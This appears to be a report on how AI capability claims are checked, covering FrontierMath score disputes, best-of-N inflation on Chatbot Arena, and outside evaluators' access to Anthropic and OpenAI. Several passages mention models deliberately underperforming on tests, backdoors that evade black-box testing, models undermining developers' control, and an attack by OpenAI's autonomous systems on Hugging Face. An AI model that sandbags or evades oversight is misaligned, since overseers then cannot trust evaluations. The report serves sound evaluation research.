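| Gemma-3-1B, no combinations | 0% | 0% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

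The first row mostly shows elicitation, because the model could already solve 89% of the problems within 64 attempts. In the second row, the share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts rose by 30 percentage points, so by Li and Liu's definition, training created some ability at that budget. Qwen3 without combinations could do each operation perfectly but never combine them, so reinforcement learning had no successful attempts to reinforce.

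Gemma looks like the clearest case of creation, but it had solved a few problems before any reinforcement learning. Qu found that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts at each. On a separate set of problems, it failed all 9,600 attempts before training and got nearly half right afterwards. If it solved each of the six training problems exactly once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000. At that rate, 9,600 attempts would all fail about 64% of the time.

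The absence of successes therefore did not mean that the ability was absent. The verdict on Gemma depends on whether a success rate of 1 in 21,000 counts as within the model's ability, and Li and Liu set no threshold for this. Qu notes that too many attempts can also mislead, because a model may eventually guess a right answer if there are few possible answers.

Donoway and colleagues offer a different measure, based on how much information the model takes from its training examples:

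EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L(θ*)

EDL stands for *excess description length*. The first term adds up how badly the model predicts each right answer yᵢ to problem xᵢ just before training on it. The second subtracts the error the final model, θ*, would make on n new answers. Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, an error of one bit per answer, and both are perfect after 1,000 examples. The EDL is about 10 bits for a model that learns the task after ten examples and about 500 bits for one that improves steadily to the end.

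*Bits That Count* applies the measure to several families of models and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching. However, a low figure does not prove that the model already had the ability, since a simple new trick may also take little information to teach. The winning moves in Taylor and colleagues' tic-tac-toe test may be an example.

### Why outsiders can seldom apply either test

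An outsider can't count a model's successes before training without the version from before training, which developers of closed models rarely sell. Nobody outside OpenAI could run a version of o3-preview that hadn't been trained on ARC puzzles, and nobody outside Google could run the Olympiad model without its extra preparation. Outsiders can compare the public weights of gpt-oss with versions they train themselves, but the comparison is only partial because OpenAI had already put the model through extensive reinforcement learning before release. Measuring EDL requires records from the training itself.

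Rare successes can also be expensive to find. If a model succeeds once in 21,000 attempts on average, an evaluator would need about 64,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. That many attempts would be cheap with a small model and five-digit strings, but would cost about $5.1 million at the $80 per attempt of AISI's simulated network attack.

Outsiders can still run the commercial model many times on a task that, according to the developer, a specially trained version solved. If the commercial model occasionally solves it too, customers have access to that ability without the special training.

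## Control of the test and the choice of results to publish

A developer can prepare its model for a test it has seen, and can publish only the best result if it tests the model in several ways. OpenAI could do both with FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI created with OpenAI's funding. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved over 25% of the problems. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. That same month, researchers reported that Meta had privately tried 27 models on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4.

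### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, in November 2024. Epoch AI described the problems as "new and unpublished" (quoted in Fortune, 2025), so they should not have been in any model's training data.

Two months later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50 problems, for which it would get only the statements. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI's competitors therefore could not study the test as OpenAI could.

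Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI then thanked OpenAI in a footnote to its paper. The footnote did not mention who owned the problems or had the solutions. Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for the work, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them this.

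OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, but nobody outside the company could check whether it kept that promise. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several checkpoints on the problems and continuing with the one that does best.

The holdout set was still unfinished in January 2025, so it could not have supported the December claim. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported its result accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on held-out problems.

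### Two scores for each model

Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, qualified the company's claim for o3 on the livestream, saying the model got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported over 32% on the first attempt, with high reasoning effort and a tool for running Python code. OpenAI called these figures provisional, and its chart showed only results without tools.

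In a comment on the forum post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer pointed out that each announcement had contained a second, much lower score.

| Model | OpenAI's higher score | OpenAI's lower score | Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 25.2% | 10% or less | About 10% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Over 32% | 10% or less | 11% |

Epoch AI's results are close to OpenAI's lower scores, so they don't show that OpenAI's figures were false. The complaint is about which figure OpenAI publicised. OpenAI's marketing compared o3's 25.2% with the previous best of 2.0%, a twelvefold lead. A score of about 10% would have been a fivefold lead, still a large advance.

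Even experts drew conclusions from the higher figure that did not hold for the released models. The former Olympiad medallist who wrote the forum post recalls that Glazer expected a model with that score to win a gold medal easily at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But as far as the medallist knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. The medallist had tested it mostly on problems from a Hungarian high-school competition, where it solved some but did somewhat worse than the medallist had in ninth grade.

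### Explanations for the gap

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons why OpenAI's scores were higher: a better private scaffold, more computing power, or a different set of problems. A difference between the models could also explain the gap.

OpenAI used a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, and Epoch AI used a later one with 290. This difference may explain part of the gap between their results, but probably not most of it. Epoch AI's score of 10% for o3 corresponds to 29 problems. If all 29 were among OpenAI's 180, and o3 would also have solved the ten problems that Epoch AI had since made public and left out of its test, o3 would have scored 39 out of 180, or 22%. The same generous assumptions give o3-mini 23%, well short of OpenAI's 32%. They also require that the models solved none of the problems added later, which is very unlikely.

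ARC Prize said the released o3 was a different model from the preview it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the product for speed and ordinary use, which might make its benchmark results differ. This explanation works less well for o3-mini, because OpenAI published the 32% result when it launched that model, and Epoch AI tested the launched model soon afterwards. OpenAI may have used another checkpoint for its test, but it did not say so.

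Python alone does not explain the gap, because Epoch AI's scaffold also let models run Python. OpenAI may have had a better scaffold, such as one that took a vote among many attempts. Glazer mentioned this possibility but did not know whether it was true.

The computing explanation has the most direct evidence. Chen's remark about o3 supports it, as does the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, which Glazer had. He described the reasoning as extremely long, with the model often catching its own errors and going back until it found a solution it was confident in. He was fairly sure that customers could not get that level of performance. Epoch AI's token limit may also have been too low. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised it tenfold, to a million tokens, because models were increasingly running out.

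The scores also suggest that OpenAI's setup helped most on hard problems. FrontierMath's problems come in tiers of increasing difficulty, and OpenAI's o3-mini run solved over 28% of Tier 3, not far below its overall score. Epoch AI found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. More time to find and correct errors could explain this difference, although the effort settings also differed.

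Extra computing therefore probably caused much of both gaps, and the change of model probably added to o3's. To measure each contribution, someone would have to run OpenAI's and Epoch AI's setups on the same checkpoint and the same problems.

### Results on the held-out problems

OpenAI's access to the solutions could also have raised its scores. The later holdout sets can be used to check this, because a model that had learned the solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI had than on the others. In 2025 Epoch AI added the harder Tier 4, which has 48 private problems. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of these, and Epoch AI withheld both for the other 20.

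The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* with its later results for GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them from the held-out set. On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions, but Epoch AI did not find this difference statistically significant.

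These results make extensive memorisation unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest advantage. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of nearly 8 points, so an advantage of less than about 15 points could easily be mistaken for chance. The held-out Tier 4 problems may also be easier than the rest, which would hide any benefit from having the other solutions. Epoch AI could check this by comparing scores on the two groups for models from Google or Anthropic, which had access to neither group. If those models also did much better on the held-out problems, the difference would be due to difficulty.

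The checks are reassuring about how OpenAI has used the benchmark, but they were done on later models and so do not directly test the o3 of December 2024.

### FrontierMath in late 2026

The June 2026 revision of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Secrecy may have let the errors last longer, since few people could read the problems. Even one of the public examples had a formula that made no sense as written, and about four months passed before a forum user reported it.

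OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September, or 40 of the 41 private problems. By 22 September it had solved the last problem that no model had solved before, henry (2026) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. Leaked solutions can't explain a score this high, because Epoch AI had withheld 20 of the original Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. The revision removed seven problems, so at least 13 of the 41 came from the withheld group. With 40 right answers, GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least 12 of those.

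FrontierMath can therefore no longer show which of the best models is ahead, though it could when o3 came out. Epoch AI has since introduced FrontierMath Erdős, whose problems were still unsolved, so Epoch had no solutions to give any developer in advance.

The announcement of GPT-6 Astra also shows how easily published scores can change. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the page from 3 September with the version online the next day. The Tier 4 scores are below, with the number of problems out of 41 that each percentage represents.

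| Model | First archived copy | Later that afternoon | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% (40) | 97.6% (40) | 97.6% (40) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% (36) | 78% (32) | 83% (34) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% (34) | 80.5% (33) | 83% (34) |

OpenAI's lead over Anthropic's model rose from four problems to eight and then fell to six. OpenAI told Forlini that scores vary by a few points with the checkpoint, scaffold and run, and that it had made corrections so that the figures best represented the available models. Some changes favoured competitors. For example, two Anthropic models gained between one and two points on a medical benchmark.

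A note on the page said that the scores were "the maximum at any effort". Taking the maximum can raise a score even if the effort setting makes no difference, because one of the runs will usually score higher by chance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that companies can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to maximise their scores. They also found that OpenAI's technical document for the model did not give the number of questions in its test for false statements.

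### How choosing the best result inflates a score

Suppose a company tests N variants of a model that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true level plus a random error with standard error σ. If the company publishes only the highest, then on average

published score = true score + c(N) × σ

where c(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.54 for ten variants, so the best of ten equally good variants will on average appear about one and a half standard errors better than it is. The chance that at least one of the ten scores above the true level is 99.9%.

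If the variants' true scores differ, the top scorer's lead over the average variant is partly real and partly luck. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true scores. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²), and a fraction τ² / (σ² + τ²) of the lead is real. If σ and τ are both 11 points, the top scorer of ten variants will lead by 24 points on average, of which 12 will be real.

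### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets anyone enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which each model i has a strength πᵢ and

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The published score is a rescaled logarithm of π. A lead of 100 points means that a model should win about 64% of the votes against its opponent, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

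*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined records of about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found 27 private variants from Meta, ten from Google and none from academic groups on the main leaderboard in the first three months of 2025. A developer could withdraw a variant without its score being published. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. The researchers say they began the study because the Arena seemed to show Cohere's open-weight model to users less often than its closed competitors.

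They submitted the same checkpoint twice, without telling the Arena, to see how much luck matters. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in Cohere's own tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena's *Our response* objects that the 17-point difference between the identical copies is ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. This is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

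The Arena's better objection is that the effect is small. In its simulation of 50 equally good variants, with 3,000 votes, the winner gained an advantage of only about 11 points. This differs from Cohere's result mostly because the Arena had measured the scores in Cohere's experiment less precisely. The scores of Cohere's identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11 if these are the usual 95% intervals. The 11-point advantage in the Arena's simulation implies a standard error of about 5.

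| Equally good variants | c(N) | Average inflation if σ is 11 points | If σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues' simulation gave much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. At Cohere's level of precision, picking the highest score among 20 equally good variants would gain about 21 points from luck alone, so most of even the smaller figure must come from differences that the simulation assumed between the variants. The Arena's *Feedback on Figure 7* likewise argues that the result depends on an arbitrary choice of spread. It adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best model.

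That last argument is only partly convincing. The variant that wins the most votes may be better at pleasing the Arena's users without being better at anything else. In an earlier reply, the Arena said it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison was disappointed by that reply and pointed out that a company could still use the scores to choose which model to release.

A company might not release the model that earned its score. Meta admitted in April 2025 that it had advertised benchmark results for a version of Llama 4 that differed from the one developers could use. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

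### The Arena as a source of training data

Private testing also lets developers see more of the prompts used in the test. When a closed model is in a comparison, the user's prompt goes to its developer's computers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. When Cohere increased the number of its variants from one to three, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

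Old prompts are useful because some of them recur. About 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much this data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different shares of Arena data. They tested the copies on 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, and GPT-4o compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is the general-knowledge test.

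| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, the gain the researchers emphasise, while general knowledge did not improve. The Arena replied that a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge is not the live leaderboard. That is a fair objection, because the gain on the leaderboard could be different. But the set's rankings agree closely with the leaderboard's, so the data would probably help there too.

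The two sides also disagreed about how much the Arena favours closed models. The Arena criticised the researchers for putting open models' share of the data at only 8.8%, when its own figure was 40.9%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions of "open". The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the researchers' figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%.

### What the Arena changed

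The Arena denied having a secret policy. It said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could test as many variants as the Arena had room for. The policy that LMArena (2025) published in May, a month after the study, says so explicitly and makes several changes:

- If a company tests more than ten variants in parallel, the Arena marks the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.
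- The Arena keeps a public list of the models it has retired. Singh and colleagues had found 205 that had almost stopped appearing, while the official list had 47.
- From July 2025 it publishes all the votes behind the public leaderboard, so that others can recalculate the rankings.

The researchers had asked for a strict limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every variant's score. The new policy contains neither. A company with ten variants does not get the provisional label, although the best of ten can benefit from luck almost as much as the best of 27.

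New votes reduce the inflation only gradually if the Arena adds them to the old ones. With 3,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 from after it, 60% of the original inflation would remain. A score calculated only from votes after the release would have no inflation from this source.

### Remedies

Holdout sets address the problem of developers seeing the test in advance. They work best if the benchmark's owner withholds the problem statements as well as the solutions, since a company with only the statements can still pay people to solve them. The owner should also include enough problems to detect a modest advantage, and have some experts outside the project check them for errors. But a holdout set would not have prevented the confusion over o3's two scores, because OpenAI could have got both on problems it had never seen by changing how much computing power the model used.

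Advance registration is meant to limit choices made after seeing the results. Before a test, the developer or evaluator records the checkpoint, problems, scaffold, token limit, number of runs and scoring rule, and which score it will headline. OpenAI would have had to decide in advance whether to headline o3's score at its ordinary setting or at its most expensive one. A company could keep its plan private by publishing a hash of it, as Anthropic did with its vulnerability reports, and releasing the plan with the results.

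Registering a test plan in advance is a weak safeguard when the company can practise on the same problems first. It could try twenty setups privately, register the best one and run it again. The new run would remove the boost that luck gave the best score, but readers would still not know how many setups the company had tried. Registration is more useful when someone else withholds the problems from the company until the plan is on record.

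Publishing every run addresses selective reporting of variants and settings. This is practical when an outsider runs the tests. The Arena knows how many variants each company has submitted and what they scored, while nobody outside OpenAI can count its private runs on FrontierMath. Epoch AI already publishes all results in some of its paid work. xAI paid it to test Grok 4 in 2025, and Epoch AI kept the right to publish all results, including a score of 2% on Tier 4. It also disclosed that server errors had affected eight of the 48 problems.

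Companies may stop testing unreleased models on the Arena if it publishes every score, since the scores could reveal their plans. The Arena could instead publish the top score among a company's variants, the number of variants tested, and the spread of their scores. Readers could then estimate how much of the top score was due to luck and subtract it.

Changes to published scores need a simpler remedy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that companies should say what changed in a test when they revise its result. Epoch AI does this for FrontierMath with a dated list of corrections and new version numbers. Readers of OpenAI's announcement, by contrast, had to find the changes in an internet archive.

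## Access granted to selected outside evaluators

AI companies have responded to doubts about their claims mainly by giving access to a few outside evaluators they chose. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements with four organisations. These evaluators can see checkpoints and internal results that customers cannot, but the companies control much of what the evaluators may publish. When METR reported on Anthropic in November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

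### What each kind of access can reveal

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. How much such a test can find depends on the access evaluators are given. Charnock and colleagues divide this into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time to test it.

With *black-box access*, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads its outputs but can't look inside it. Customers have this too, but a company can also give an evaluator several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the model's full written reasoning, and the ability to switch off safety filters. These help an evaluator avoid mistaking a refusal for an inability, as could have happened with gpt-oss in biology. Black-box results still depend heavily on the evaluator's skill at drawing out what the model can do,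 and they are unreliable for finding backdoors, hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

*Grey-box access* adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and permission to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. The evaluator may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. If a model has a 1% chance of giving a particular one-word answer, an evaluator would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but could read the 1% directly from the log-probabilities. Log-probabilities help less on long tasks, where a right answer can take many forms. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting misses, as the experiments with password-locked models showed.

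With *white-box access*, an evaluator can read and change a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and train the model towards any objective. This access offers the best chance of detecting a model that hides its ability. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model.

Information about the model helps an evaluator find other errors. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of disclosure (minimal, substantial and comprehensive) for four types of information. The last column below applies their scheme to disputes over capability scores.

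| Information | Minimal disclosure | Comprehensive disclosure | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Topics included and left out | Detailed breakdown, with controlled searches of the data | Special preparation for a test that looks like general ability |
| Deployment | System prompt and tools | Design of the scaffold | A low score due to the outsider's weaker scaffold |
| Internal tests | Brief statements about the results | Full reports and transcripts | Selective reporting or a faulty method |
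| Safeguards | A list of them | Filter thresholds and safety training data | A filter or refusal that looks like inability |

ARC Prize had very little of this information about o3-preview. A company can also make a formal statement about results it keeps private. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal ones. Such an assurance is useful evidence if the company is honest, but METR could not judge from it how good the internal tests were.

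Time determines how much of this access an evaluator can use. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators can usually apply existing tests and find obvious problems, but can't design new tests, build a scaffold for the model or rerun tests that failed. Their example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Apollo Research and AISI had for a week at most. METR made a similar complaint about o3 and o4-mini in 2025. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected more elicitation could produce higher scores. So although a rushed test can prove that a model has an ability, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

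The company may keep changing the model during a longer test, so the evaluators may measure a different checkpoint from the one customers get.

One kind of access can't fully replace another. An evaluator who had complete information about the training data but only black-box access to the model would still find some backdoors very hard to detect. An evaluator with only a week can make little use of thousands of pages of internal test records. But access to log-probabilities can partly make up for limited time, because the evaluator needs fewer samples for the same precision.

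### The access levels and the EU code

Charnock and colleagues combine these types of access into three levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including checkpoints and helpful-only versions | Minimal, but more about safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and log-probabilities | Also sampling settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
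| AL3 | White-box | Also details of the training data, the scaffold's design and full internal reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the results |

The levels distinguish kinds of model access well but barely differ in how much time evaluators get. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators at AL1 lack the time to rerun tests or design their own, yet elsewhere they treat 20 business days as enough for both. Their table shows that the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not reach the lowest level, because they had about a quarter of the minimum time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 with little security risk.

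They base the levels on the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose commitments apply to companies that sign it. In their account, it covers the main things an evaluator needs:

- **Access.** Companies must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. For monitoring after release, this includes the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their written reasoning.
- **Information.** Evaluation teams must receive training data, test sets, the system prompt and past results, where these suit the risk and the method.
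- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Elicitation.** Companies should minimise the risk that a test underestimates the model, including because the model deliberately underperforms.

The code does not say what "appropriate" access means in practice. A company can meet the standard through "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues match to AL1, AL2 and AL3. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently. A standard based on common practice is easy to satisfy if every company gives little access. The 20-day figure is more useful to evaluators, because anyone can compare it with the time a company allowed.

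### Evaluators inside the companies

By autumn 2026 some evaluators wanted to work inside the companies, because a test just before release comes too late to catch some problems. Their main example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

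In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators and giving them employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement with METR on 15 October. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it will let evaluators see the information and publish "reasoned conclusions" instead. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace.

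Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September too. What the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was more limited. It named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the company's control over them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months.
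- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including any that the company's own tests missed. It can sample checkpoints from the run and choose its own priorities within the agreed limits.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

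Goodfire's work brings an outside organisation close to the white-box access that nobody had tried in January. But all four projects are about how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, and none is designed to check a headline capability score, such as a result on FrontierMath.

The table compares the three arrangements with the most detailed public terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
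|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, with access like an employee's | Selected checkpoints, training data, test results and staff | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests and records |
| Company's control over the report | No veto, but can require redactions | Can request redactions, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; bars results on internal-only models |
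| What the company supplies | Equipment and workspace | Tools and computing | Computing, equipment and workspace, but no fee |

The developer chose the evaluator in every case. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who take part and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that staff can request more access during the six weeks, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

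The ban on publishing results from internal-only models matters most for disputes about capability. Claims about a model are hardest for outsiders to check when only its developer can run it, as with o3-preview or the model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under these terms, Transluce could test such a model but not publish the results. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company would at least read them.

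A developer can also delay publication. OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The delay is sensible for a security flaw, which attackers could use if the report came out before the fix, but less so for a capability score, because there is nothing to repair.

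Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

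Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, makes the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the assessors seem allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

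The money also comes from the developers, directly or indirectly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake has a reason to avoid offending its client. Transluce avoids that incentive by refusing payment, but it still needs OpenAI's goodwill to get the broader access it hopes for in 2027.

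### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's research shows how much an outside evaluator with inside access can add. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research substantially, but by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the report and the figures behind it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. The private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

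The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader could reasonably have understood it to mean 1.3 or 1.5, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Testing the commercial model would not have exposed this, because the claim was about work inside the company.

The difference affected a judgement about safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's threshold for an early warning.

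METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives readers little of the evidence for its conclusions about the speed-up. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. To keep confidential details from other developers, it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

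These redactions were much more serious than those in METR's earlier report on GPT-5. METR's Sato said that the GPT-5 report left out some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of a checklist, and background on an interim report, and that none of this had affected the conclusions. In the Anthropic assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Outsiders might have weighed it differently, but they could not see it.

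### Audit laws and bills

All these arrangements are voluntary, so a company could end them. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but a pledge is weaker than a legal duty.

An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Developers can't avoid these audits by withdrawing an invitation to evaluators. But an audit need not involve rerunning capability tests, so the law may do little to settle disputes about scores.

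Members of Congress have proposed more direct control, though none of their bills had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three that would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would choose those evaluators, the largest difference from the current arrangements.

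### Security, misuse and staff time

The main argument against wider access is that it could help someone steal a model or its secrets. Evaluators are attractive targets. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and ran up a large bill on public models. In May, attackers systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information either time, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

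Charnock and colleagues point out that a company can give evaluators even deep access through an API or on its own premises, without the weights ever leaving its computers. Some risk remains, because someone with log-probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design, and someone with white-box access might in principle recover some of the weights. The risk grows with the depth of access, which is a reason to reserve white-box tests for cases that need them.

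Evaluators could also misuse or leak what they receive. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a careless one could reveal a method for defeating the safety filters. Someone who works for several developers might unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest screening staff, recording what they do, limiting each person to the information the job requires, and closing accounts automatically when the work ends. It is encouraging that auditors and inspectors in other industries already work under such rules, but Charnock and colleagues have not tested how well the rules would protect an AI model.

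Technical tools might eventually allow deeper tests with less trust between developers and evaluators. In a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, an evaluator could run a test without seeing the model or revealing the test questions to the developer, so holdout sets would stay private. But enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and related cryptographic methods are too slow for very large models.

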